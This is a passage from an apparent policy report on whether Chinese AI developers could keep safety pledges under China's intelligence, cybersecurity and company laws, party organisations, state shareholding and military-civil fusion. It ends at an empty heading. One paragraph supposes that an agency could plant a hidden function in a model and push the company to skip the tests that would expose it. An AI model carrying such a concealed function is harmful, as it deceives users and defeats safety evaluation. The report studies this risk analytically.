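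An AI developer would also have to consider the Cybersecurity Law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version amended in October 2025. Article 30 requires network operators, which would include any company offering a chatbot online, to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 24 gives users some protection. It forbids providers to install malicious programs and requires them to repair security flaws and tell users about them, but providers must also report the flaws to the authorities. The amended law also commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision of AI. The law applies to networks inside mainland China. Other recent laws reach further, and China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, describes a trend towards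 using law to assert power abroad.

### How far the duty to help extends

Tanner's article remains the best-known case for reading the Intelligence Law broadly. He argued that the drafters were shifting the obligations of companies and citizens from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law had required them to help counter spying against China, while the Intelligence Law required them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. The new law also left "intelligence" undefined and tied intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which covers economic, technological and cultural matters as well as military ones.

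The May 2017 draft listed those who had to help, including state organs, political parties, social organisations and enterprises, while the final text refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner and later lawyers drew opposite conclusions from this change. Tanner thought the drafters had accepted a softer version, though he doubted it would bring foreign businesses much relief. Carlsson thinks the legislators deliberately dropped the list so that no kind of organisation could fall outside the law. Her reading is more natural, since an enterprise is an organisation. Under either reading, the change does not exempt a company like DeepSeek.

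Some readings of the law go beyond its text. The Jamestown Foundation (2024), an American research institute, wrote in a brief on TikTok that Article 7 prohibits companies from withholding data from intelligence agencies. Article 7 doesn't mention data, and the power to take files comes from Article 16, which requires approval. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, went further, describing the law as compelling Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The articles oblige people to help the agencies, which falls short of ordering them to spy.

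Gu Bin, an academic at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defends the narrow reading. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* quotes his *Financial Times* article, which argued that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. The law doesn't use the word "defensive", but Article 11 gives him some support because it directs the intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security and interests. However, Article 2 also tasks them with informing major national decisions and safeguarding economic and social development, and Article 10 provides for them to work abroad.

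Even if Gu is right, his limit would do little to protect an AI company. An agency could describe almost any interest in a powerful model as defensive, for example by saying it needed the model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks before a foreign service did. The agency could then use the same model to find weaknesses in foreign networks.

Other writers object less to the broad reading than to the alarm about it. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) called the law partly an attempt to catch up with structures that other countries had built decades earlier. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, thought that people had blown China's recent security laws out of proportion. Both could be right about the novelty of the law without making it any less useful to an officer who wants a company's help. (Whether American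 agencies have similar powers is a separate question, and an important one for judging American pledges.)

### The legal opinion Huawei obtained

The most detailed case for a narrow reading of the law came from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, which was trying to persuade foreign governments to let it supply their 5G networks. Yang (2019), in the *Financial Times* article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, reported that Huawei had commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, in May 2018. Yang put four of the opinion's claims to outside experts.

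The opinion's strongest claim is that no law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a product through which someone could take data. The Intelligence Law doesn't mention backdoors, and the Cybersecurity Law's ban on malicious programs supports the claim. But Article 14 of the Intelligence Law doesn't list the kinds of help an agency may demand, so the omission is weak evidence that an agency can't demand a backdoor. Lester Ross, a lawyer at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate.

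Zhong Lun also relied on the protection of lawful interests. But whether a company has a lawful interest in refusing depends on whether the demand is lawful, and the company can't ask a court to decide that before it complies. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked Yang for anonymity, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson replied that cases were rare, so the lack of published precedent was normal.

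The third claim was that the law doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, gave a similar assurance in March 2019, saying that China asks its companies to obey local laws overseas. Beijing could change that policy without amending any law. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer, considered the question of territory a distraction, because anyone who refused the state would face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

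Zhong Lun argued that the authorities can demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. Yang replied that the authorities have interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate charity workers and Chinese employees of foreign media.

*Lawfare by proxy*, from the Czech China research project Sinopsis, attacked the independence of Zhong Lun's opinion for Huawei. One of the opinion's two authors was a Communist Party member whom the party had honoured as an outstanding lawyer, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment and prison. Huawei had also presented a review by the London firm Clifford Chance as independent support, although the firm had stated that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. These are good reasons to doubt that Zhong Lun could have reached the opposite conclusion, but they don't refute its reading of the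 statute, which is right about backdoors as far as the wording goes.

The opinion does not seem to have helped Huawei much. Reynolds reported in *US Legal Expert* that Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, had replied in writing that Beijing could still force the company to build a backdoor. The FCC formally designated Huawei a national security threat in its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020).

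Huawei's critics also made a more basic argument, that a statute limits the security services only if someone can enforce the limits against them. Carlsson observes that companies find official demands hard to resist because China's legal system is part of the party-state, and she attributes this to power and custom rather than to any law. Sinopsis agrees that practice matters more than the wording of the law, and suggests that foreign governments cite Article 7 so often because quoting a law is easier than explaining a political system.

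If Chinese companies already had to help the security services before 2017, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law added little to the state's power, and repealing it would remove little. This weakens both the critics' preferred evidence and Huawei's defence. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, makes a similar judgement, noting that the law gives official sanction to things the services had long done, including compelling citizens to cooperate. The law is therefore better evidence of what the authorities expect than of why companies comply.

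### Which companies in a group the law covers

*Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the Intelligence Law covers every company established in China, whether its owners are Chinese or foreign, state or private. The report also concludes that whether the law applies to a company outside China depends on where its parent company is based. A Chinese developer might argue that the law does not apply to a company it registers abroad to serve foreign customers, but on this reading the place of registration does not settle the question.

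The authorities have three ways to reach a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. They could claim jurisdiction over it directly, because nothing in the law limits its reach to Chinese territory and a company's nationality often follows its headquarters. They could approach the subsidiary's Chinese directors or staff, since the law appears to bind Chinese citizens wherever they live. Or they could ask the parent to use its ordinary powers as owner to instruct the subsidiary or replace its managers. Zhong Lun's argument is weakest against the third way, because the parent's powers do not depend on any theory of international law.

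A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary must comply with the law, but the duty doesn't extend to the parent company, which the subsidiary can't control. Chinese citizens who work at a foreign company abroad would technically have the duty too, although obeying it could break local law. Carlsson adds that citizenship may matter less than it seems, because the authorities can pressure people through relatives or property in China.

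The Swedish firm read an English translation literally, applied general principles of international law, and expressly didn't interpret the law as a Chinese court would. The report therefore shows how broadly the law could be read, though an agency might not use it that broadly. The finding relevant to safety pledges is that registering a subsidiary abroad or appointing foreign managers doesn't put a Chinese company's models out of the state's reach as long as people in China control the group and hold a copy of the weights.

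### What is known about its use

None of these writers describes an agency using the Intelligence Law against an AI developer. The best-documented example of a technology company giving up a user's data involved an American company, Yahoo, which provided information about the emails of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005, twelve years before the law was passed. This fits the view that the law wrote down an existing practice.

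Huawei has said that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work. But a *Le Monde* investigation, cited by The Strategist, found that someone had stolen data from the African Union's headquarters over five years. Huawei was the main supplier of the building's communications equipment. The Strategist calls this negligence "at best" and says it is hard to imagine that the company knew nothing. However, supplying a network that someone else breaks into isn't evidence of helping them, and UTS (2022), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, called claims of Huawei's involvement in espionage "vague and poorly substantiated".

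Evidence of refusal is just as scarce. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request from Beijing, except by leaving the country. Alibaba and Tencent's reported refusal to share loan data for a credit-scoring scheme is weak evidence here, because refusing to join such a scheme is much safer than refusing a state security officer.

Secrecy makes this silence hard to interpret. Article 7 obliges a company to keep an agency's work secret, and an employee who leaks it risks detention under Article 29. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the agencies make regular demands on AI companies and that they make none. If they make none, no case will ever come to light. If they make regular demands and secrecy holds with probability 0.9, the observer will still see nothing nine times out of ten. Seeing nothing then lowers the probability of regular demands from 0.50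 only to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 0.47

If we start with a 50% chance that the state has made demands of Chinese technology companies under the law, and such demands always stay secret, nine years without a public case leaves that chance at 50%. If they stay secret only half the time, it falls to 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 33%. How reassuring the lack of public cases is therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the demands were to stay secret. Perfect secrecy may be unrealistic for routine demands, because these companies employ many people, some of whom later move abroad. But a few requests a year to a handful of trusted engineers could easily stay hidden.

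Writing about Huawei, the American think tank CNAS (2019) argued that Western governments should not assume that Chinese companies act as agents of the party, because the companies still make their own business decisions. But it said that laws, unwritten rules and party committees inside companies make it very hard for outsiders to tell which decisions are the company's and which are the party's. The Cipher Brief concludes from the same uncertainty that the only prudent course is to treat every Chinese company as a potential intelligence collector. That may be reasonable for a government choosing who builds its telephone network, where one hidden act could do great harm, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the state asks companies to help with intelligence work.

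### Applying the law to a safety pledge

Suppose one of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company decides this crosses its threshold and withholds the model, as it promised. State security officers then learn of the model and want it.

Intelligence officers could easily call their interest in an AI model intelligence work, because the law describes such work so loosely. A model that breaks into networks is a tool for gathering information abroad. The argument would be harder to make for a model that could help people make biological weapons, but preventing threats to national security is among the purposes in Article 2, and officers could say that they needed to study the risk.

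The agency could then demand the model. Because weights are files, approved officers may examine or take them under Article 16, and Article 14 would let them require engineers to help run the model or remove its safeguards. They could ask for less, such as an account on the company's servers without the usual restrictions, or records of what particular customers had typed. Handing over those records would also conflict with the data-security promise in the AIIA Commitments.

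The Seoul text provides for sharing sensitive information with home governments, so telling officials what the model can do would be consistent with it. Giving an intelligence service the model itself is much harder to reconcile with a promise not to deploy it, even if the public never gains access.

The company would also have to keep the handover secret, because disclosing it would reveal intelligence secrets. Seoul signatories promise to account publicly for how they keep their commitments, but the company could truthfully report that it had not released the model and omit the handover. Nothing in the articles plainly requires a company to publish a false statement, though an incomplete one might be almost as misleading. A foreign reader could not distinguish the company's safety report from that of a company that had received no demand.

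Safety testing is a different matter, because cancelling a test doesn't normally help anyone gather intelligence. An officer who simply thought that red-teaming was a waste of time would have no basis in Article 14 for stopping it. The law could interfere in narrower ways:

- An agency in a hurry could take a model before the company had finished testing it.
- If an agency had put a hidden function into a model, it could want the company to avoid tests that might expose it. The Cybersecurity Law's ban on malicious programs would stand against this, but the company would have nobody independent to appeal to.
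- An agency could insist that the results of a test stay secret, including from a foreign safety institute.

Companies might limit their own safety testing and disclosure. Carlsson argues that China's secrecy laws can discourage companies from investigating their business partners thoroughly, because they can't predict what sensitive information they will uncover. Dangerous-capability tests are similarly unpredictable. A company that discovers its model can attack power grids may have created information that the state considers a secret, and an employee who emails it to researchers in London could be taking a personal risk. The cautious choice would be to test or publish less. I know of no case of either, but because this requires no order, it could happen more often than restrictions the state orders directly.

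Of the demands the state might make, the Intelligence Law least supports an order to release a withheld model to the public. Publishing the weights would give foreign intelligence services the same tool as China's own, and it is difficult to see how that would be "necessary" support for intelligence work. The exception would be a model that had a hidden function and that an agency wanted people abroad to use. Officials who wanted a release for ordinary reasons, such as growth or national prestige, would have to act through regulators, owners or the party, whose powers do not come from this law.

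In the earlier inequality, R > G + P, the Intelligence Law affects more than the penalty P. Its duty of secrecy also lowers R, the loss from breaking the pledge, and compensation further reduces what a company loses by complying. If a handover is secret, R could be close to zero, and even a company that sincerely wanted to refuse would have only its conscience to weigh against the penalty. The law's text establishes that the state claims the power to compel this kind of help, but not how large P is in practice or whether any agency has wanted a model that a company was holding back.

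The law also makes the Seoul promise not to develop a model a stronger safeguard than the promise not to deploy one, because an agency can quietly copy a finished model that a company has decided not to deploy. Officers could try to make the company train a model, and Article 12 allows the agencies to entrust work to cooperating organisations. But a large training run takes months, a great many chips and a sizeable staff, so it is much harder to demand in secret than a set of files.

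## Party organisations and state shareholders inside Chinese AI companies

Officials who wanted a company to release a model it had withheld might find it easier to use influence inside the company than to rely on the National Intelligence Law. The Communist Party has branches in private as well as state-owned companies, and Chinese city and district governments own shares in AI developers, including Zhipu. Critics of the safety pledges can cite both as evidence that the party-state already has a say in these companies' decisions. The extent of its influence depends on what a party branch or a minority shareholder can do.

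### What a party organisation may do

Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for party organisations inside companies and requires companies to provide the conditions they need for their activities. Under the party's constitution, any workplace with at least three full party members should form an organisation, which may be a small branch or a large committee. The party has about 100 million members, so a company with a few hundred graduates on its staff will almost always meet this threshold, whoever owns it.

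The party constitution gives party organisations different jobs in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021) point out in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* that these committees helped choose managers long before the current leadership came to power. In a private company, the party organisation is supposed to promote the party's policies, see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and help the business develop. These duties do not entitle it to appoint the chief executive or decide when a product launches.

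Among the companies that signed the AIIA Commitments, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary therefore have party committees with a formal role in major decisions. The general rules do not give party organisations at Zhipu, MiniMax or DeepSeek such a role. But a party branch without formal powers can still pass on information. If a company were holding back a finished model, its branch secretary could tell the district party committee, and officials would learn of a conflict case that the company might have preferred to keep quiet.

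### Party clauses in company charters

In 2015 the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, told state-owned enterprises to strengthen the party's role and write it into their articles of association, which set out how a company is run. A 2017 template contained ten clauses, some of them symbolic, such as a promise to set up a party committee, and others that gave the party a role in decisions or appointments.

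Lin and Milhaupt used this campaign to measure political conformity. They searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen for charter changes made between 2015 and 2018, and recorded by hand which clauses each company had adopted. About 87% of companies controlled by the central government had adopted at least one, as had 91% of those controlled by local governments and nearly 6% of private companies. The policy did not apply to private companies, and the researchers found no official statement from those years suggesting that private companies should follow it.

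The private companies mostly chose the clauses that cost them least. The table gives the share of adopting companies that included each clause.

| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Pay for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
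| Management consults the party committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Same person is chairman and party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The third row is the most relevant to a safety pledge, because holding back a flagship model would probably count as a major decision. The 36.6% is 53 companies, about 2% of the private companies in the study. Lin and Milhaupt consider even these clauses a reason for concern about the independence of private boards.

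Private companies with political connections were more likely to add party-building clauses to their charters. The study counted a company as connected if its chief executive or a director had held a government or party post of at least division rank, a middle rank. Of the private companies that adopted clauses, 64% were connected, compared with 47% of those that did not. That implies an adoption rate of roughly 8% for connected companies and 4% for the others. Connections also did little to predict which clauses a company adopted. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that private companies adopted the clauses mainly as a noisy signal of loyalty. A Chinese company's safety pledge to a foreign government may similarly be a gesture that requires little of the company and is aimed at an audience it needs.

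State shareholding better predicted the content. Among private adopters, companies with ten percentage points more direct state ownership adopted on average about half a clause more, mostly on personnel. Size also mattered, as large private companies chose clauses in much the same pattern as state-owned ones.

Lin and Milhaupt's study is strong evidence of what companies wrote, because it covers a whole market and charter changes are public. It can't show that a party committee ever changed a decision, since companies might ignore a consultation clause or consult the party without one. The link between the clauses and political connections doesn't establish cause either. A well-connected director may have proposed the clauses, or a company that depended on officials may have both hired the director and adopted the clauses. Lin and Milhaupt checked the state-owned companies that had not adopted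 the clauses and found that only three of 113 already consulted their party committees in the way the template described. They report no such check for private companies, where practice could differ more from the text.

The data also end in 2018. The private rate has probably risen since, because in December 2019 the party leadership and the cabinet called for the first time on private companies to set up party committees and carry out party-building. Information technology, however, had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry, at 16.5% across all types of owner.

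A foreign or Hong Kong listing seems to have led state-owned companies to adopt about 1.2 fewer of the ten clauses, mainly omitting those on personnel, though companies with such a listing were no less likely to amend their charters. *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) uses the reactions of Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong to examine how a company's stakeholders together shape the market's response to political interference. The effect of listing is relevant to Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Lin and Milhaupt measured it for state-owned companies, and very few of the private companies in their sample had a second listing.

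### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. An ordinary 1% stake would give the state almost no control, but these rights let it, at little cost, see the company's plans and take part in discussing them. Beijing has used golden shares mostly in internet and media companies, where its main concern is content.

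A director who can veto a launch could help enforce a safety pledge by stopping a dangerous model that the rest of the board wanted to sell. Forcing a launch is harder for a single director, because other directors have to agree and engineers have to do the work. But a director who can veto budgets or senior appointments could offer to approve them in return for a release.

### Who owns Zhipu

Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026 under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. China Daily (2026) named Alibaba, Tencent and "several local government funds" among its backers. The company's listing disclosures make it possible to identify the government investors. The table lists investment funds with a stake of at least 1% where a public body controls the manager or supplied most of the money.

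| Fund | Public body behind it | Who manages it | Stake at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | Private firm | 3.57% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | State | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | State | 1.88% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | Private firm | 1.88% |
| Dachen Chuanghong | Hunan province | State | 1.87% |
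| AI Fund | City of Beijing | State and private firm jointly | 1.81% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National social security fund | Private firm | 1.52% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | City of Hangzhou | State | 1.31% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | State | 1.13% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu's high-tech zone | State | 1.13% |

Together these funds held about 18%, including about 11% held by funds with a state or jointly run manager. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a page on an investor data site, also lists a 3.53% stake held by a technology-transfer company named after Tsinghua, the state university where Zhipu began. If that is right, the total is about 21.5%. A foreign state also had a stake through Saudi Aramco's venture arm, which held 1.13%.

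The founders hold more, and they vote together. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock exchange filing of 9 July, describes an agreement of April 2023 under which five founders and three partnerships act in concert as shareholders. The group had 30.2% at listing and 29.8% in July, and the sale of new shares announced in that filing was to reduce it to 28.6%. Liu Debing, the chairman, directs most of these votes because he runs the three partnerships, two of which hold shares for employees. Counting those, he commanded about 23% of the company at listing. (etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong market-data page, gives him 20.82%, but that leaves out the shares that trade in Hong Kong.)

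Changing the charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so anyone with more than a third of those votes can block a change. The founders hold 28.6% of all shares, enough to block a change if turnout is below about 86%. They could therefore probably keep out a clause giving the party a say over releases, though they would need other shareholders' votes to pass a clause of their own. The government funds could block a change only if turnout fell below about 54% and ten funds answering to ten different public bodies all voted the same way.

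No fund seems to have kept a golden share in Zhipu. Its early investors had special rights, including the right to nominate directors, but these all ended when the company listed. etnet lists nine directors, including three of the founders and three independent members. Legend Capital, a venture capital firm, had nominated one of the others.

Much of what ties Zhipu to the state does not appear in its share register. The Exchange Asia's news report *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* credited Zhipu's backers, which include local government funds, with helping it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. Its customers include public bodies, and it has built a model that helps a city run its buses. Li Juanzi, a founder and director, leads a research group at Tsinghua that works closely with Zhipu's core technical team. Zhipu had close to 900 staff in mid-2025,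 so it almost certainly has at least three party members, the number at which a company must set up a party organisation.

Both sides also advertise the relationship. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as a milestone for the city in the global race to build large models. In its July filing, Zhipu told investors it wanted to become a "standard-bearer for China's original technology". Such language makes a company harder for officials to attack, but it would also make it more awkward for the company to tell them that its best model must not be released.

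### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On paper, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, and his hedge fund paid for its early work. In 2026 DeepSeek raised a large round of outside funding. Investors with small stakes could not outvote him, but they could have negotiated a board seat or a veto, like those that come with a golden share. The terms of the round would therefore be better evidence of his freedom than the size of the stakes sold.

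Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both MiniMax and Zhipu. They are private companies with a great deal to lose from a dispute with Beijing. Private shareholders, like state ones, can pass on official pressure, perhaps without mentioning where it came from.

### Whether ownership gives a veto

A defender of the pledges could argue from these registers that the founders make the final decisions. State shareholders hold scattered minority stakes in Zhipu, and the founders run the company, so an official who wanted to overturn a safety decision would first have to persuade people who own far more of the company. The charter study supports the view that ownership matters. State-owned companies adopted party clauses about fifteen times as often as private ones, and they were less likely to adopt them where large outside shareholders held more of the stock.

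Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggest, and more control over private ones. Large, successful companies of both kinds receive subsidies, stay close to those in power and carry out state policy. Milhaupt and Zheng say such companies are distinguished by their "capture of the state", meaning the favours and influence they have gained from officials, rather than by who owns their shares. Borkson, reporting on a lecture by Milhaupt, gives the example of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, whose ultimate owners were 51% state and 49% private. Milhaupt also noted that state-owned companies sometimes refuse to carry out government policy, especially in real estate.

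The charter study describes a case in which minority shareholders blocked party clauses for only four months. In January 2017, Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled company, asked its shareholders to approve the clauses and fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In response, officials suspended such votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The company proposed the clauses again in May, and they passed almost unanimously.

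Singapore's state holding company, Temasek, owns large stakes in many listed companies, but structural safeguards, some of them constitutional, keep politicians out of those companies' management. China has no such barrier between its state shareholders and the party. An 18% state stake could therefore give politicians much more influence over a company in China than in Singapore.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 6% adoption rate covers all private listed companies, most of which are of little political interest, while Milhaupt and Zheng's claim is about large, successful ones, a group that includes leading AI developers. The large private companies in the charter study did behave more like state-owned ones. But Milhaupt and Zheng's argument only partly supports critics of Chinese pledges. In their account, private ownership offers little protection from the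 state, but state ownership also gives officials less control than outsiders assume, and a company with enough influence may be able to bargain.

### Delaying a release

If Zhipu found that a finished model crossed one of its safety thresholds and wanted to delay the release for six months, the government funds would have no direct way to stop the delay, because shareholders don't normally vote on product launches. The funds would have to help replace the directors, and their 18% is far short of the majority needed. They also couldn't threaten to sell quickly, because the law bars pre-listing investors from selling until January 2027.

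The state would have better ways to apply pressure as a customer, regulator and patron, and these wouldn't require it to own shares. A city government could award its next contract to a competitor, or a state-owned enterprise could decide not to renew. This pressure would add to P, the penalty for refusing the government in the inequality R > G + P, and would affect DeepSeek or MiniMax in the same way if they had similar contracts. The United States has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which means the company needs a licence to receive American exports. This probably makes the goodwill of domestic customers more valuable to it.

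Ordinary investors might be at least as impatient. Zhipu spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025 and earned 191 million yuan in revenue. It planned to raise HK$31.4 billion in July 2026 and spend it by the end of 2027. These sums raise G, the gain from selling the model, whether or not officials take an interest. A company in this position has strong reasons to release a model without being told to, so an outsider who saw it abandon a delay could easily blame the party for a decision made under market pressure.

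Public bodies wouldn't all want the same thing. Haidian district, as a shareholder, would lose money if the delay hurt the share price, but it would lose more if the model caused a public disaster and the central authorities punished the company. A ministry might want the model as proof that China had caught up, while a regulator worried about fraud or cyberattacks might be glad to see it held back. A safety team that wanted to keep its pledge could seek support from one part of the state against another, and the party branch could help it do so.

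The two accounts of ownership differ on which company would give way to state pressure first. If shareholdings are decisive, Zhipu is the most exposed of the three companies, and DeepSeek was the least exposed, at least before its funding round. If Milhaupt and Zheng are right, DeepSeek's fame and importance to national policy could make it the more likely target, and Liang's control of the shares would mostly determine whom officials contacted.

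## Military-civil fusion and AI companies' work for the Chinese military

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has more use for a powerful AI model than most of the public bodies that own shares in AI developers. It buys AI systems from companies and universities, and Communist Party policy has long encouraged private firms to sell to it. American officials have accused Zhipu and DeepSeek of helping the PLA. A company's technology can reach an army without anyone telling the company to supply it, so such help does not prove that the companies follow state orders, though critics of their safety pledges treat it as proof.

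### The policy and its tools

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and capital between its civilian economy and its military. Weinstein (2021), then a researcher at CSET, described it to a US congressional commission as "a holistic approach to national development".

The idea behind military-civil fusion goes back at least to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy, and in 2017 the party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it. Deng had mainly wanted defence companies to help the civilian economy, but Xi also wanted civilian companies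 to compete for defence work.

The government pursues military-civil fusion mostly by offering companies money and access to military work. Local governments have built industrial parks for companies with military uses, and since 2015 the PLA has opened public websites where private companies can bid for contracts. The PLA also runs competitions modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Officials and investors have created more than 35 military-civil fusion funds since 2015, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. The actual total is probably lower, because some funds have not spent what they raised and may have claimed more than they had.

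Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues could not say why, but they see no change in Beijing's goals for the defence sector. One plausible reason is that the phrase had become a liability abroad, since the Trump administration cited it in May 2020 when restricting visas for Chinese students and researchers.

### Incentives and compulsion

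Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence had made a similar claim, and the investor Peter Thiel thought that China's constitution required it. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai responded to these claims in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021).

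Kania and Laskai found no statute that obliges companies to take part in military-civil fusion. The amendment Thiel seemed to have in mind was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members, and it mentions fusion only in a list of national strategies. The legislature put a law promoting fusion on its agenda in 2012 but had not passed one when they wrote. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the policy back. The general security laws are vague enough to support a demand for a company's technology, but Kania and Laskai doubted that the state could use them routinely for this purpose.

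Some analysts think military-civil fusion relies more on incentives than on coercion. A modern weapon contains thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and officials can't force that many companies to work together well. As of 2019, Chinese experts estimated that only about 2% of private high-tech companies did any defence work, up from less than 1% in 2010. Companies also stalled when officials made demands. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then delivered it as paper printouts. This example is weaker evidence now, because the same regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 over its handling of data.

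Kania and Laskai also conceded that the party-state doesn't need a law to obtain a technology it badly wants, and that coercion can work when officials target a particular invention. This concession matters more for safety pledges than their main argument does, because a dangerous model that a company withholds is a single finished product, and taking one product is much easier than securing the willing cooperation of a whole industry. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) later called the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy for overtaking the United States, especially in emerging technologies such as AI. That judgement concerns the policy's importance and is compatible with her earlier view that it seldom relies on force.

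Some of the rules keep companies out of military work. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences required for full participation, though Kania and Laskai thought officials might make exceptions for valuable firms. The security company 360, which later signed the AIIA Commitments, gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, and its shareholders include Saudi Aramco's venture arm. If the rule still applies, Zhipu would struggle to win sensitive weapons contracts, though it could presumably still sell ordinary software to the PLA.

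### What contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues assembled what they believe is the largest public dataset of the PLA's AI suppliers. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, sorted them with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition covers drones, virtual-reality trainers and logistics systems as well as language models.

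The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where possible, then classified only the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The table shows how they classified those 338.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value, where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
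| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value and the share of notices that gave a value. The companies without declared state ownership, most of them founded after 2010, won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the total published value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and CETC, an electronics group, won 90, the most of any state-owned company.

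The private suppliers that the study profiles mostly make drones, satellite software and combat simulators, and none of them signed the Seoul Commitments. The supplier most closely connected to a safety pledge is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other private supplier. One was for a speech-processing and translation system and another was for a decision-support system. iFlytek, which signed the AIIA Commitments, sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives.

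Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation won five and holds patents on air-combat algorithms. Both are founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international talks on AI safety. Foreign governments that refused to discuss safety with anyone who worked for the PLA would therefore lose some of their main Chinese counterparts.

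Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for these contracts, most of which were small. Military work can bring higher margins than civilian sales, along with subsidies, prestige and invitations to bid for non-public contracts. Companies seem to be competing for business they want. This doesn't establish that any of them could safely refuse the PLA, because companies that want the work don't test whether they could refuse it. McFaul and colleagues consider it unclear whether the fusion policy caused the growth in private suppliers, because China's technology sector was expanding quickly anyway.

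The notices also exclude classified contracts, about a quarter give no value, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. The researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of their ownership, and expect many of the private suppliers to have hidden or informal ties to the state. If a small contractor builds a planning tool on DeepSeek's published weights, the notice may name only the contractor. A developer's absence from the list of winners is therefore weak evidence that the PLA doesn't use its models, and a tender that mentions a model is equally weak evidence that the developer supplied anything.

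### Zhipu and the Entity List

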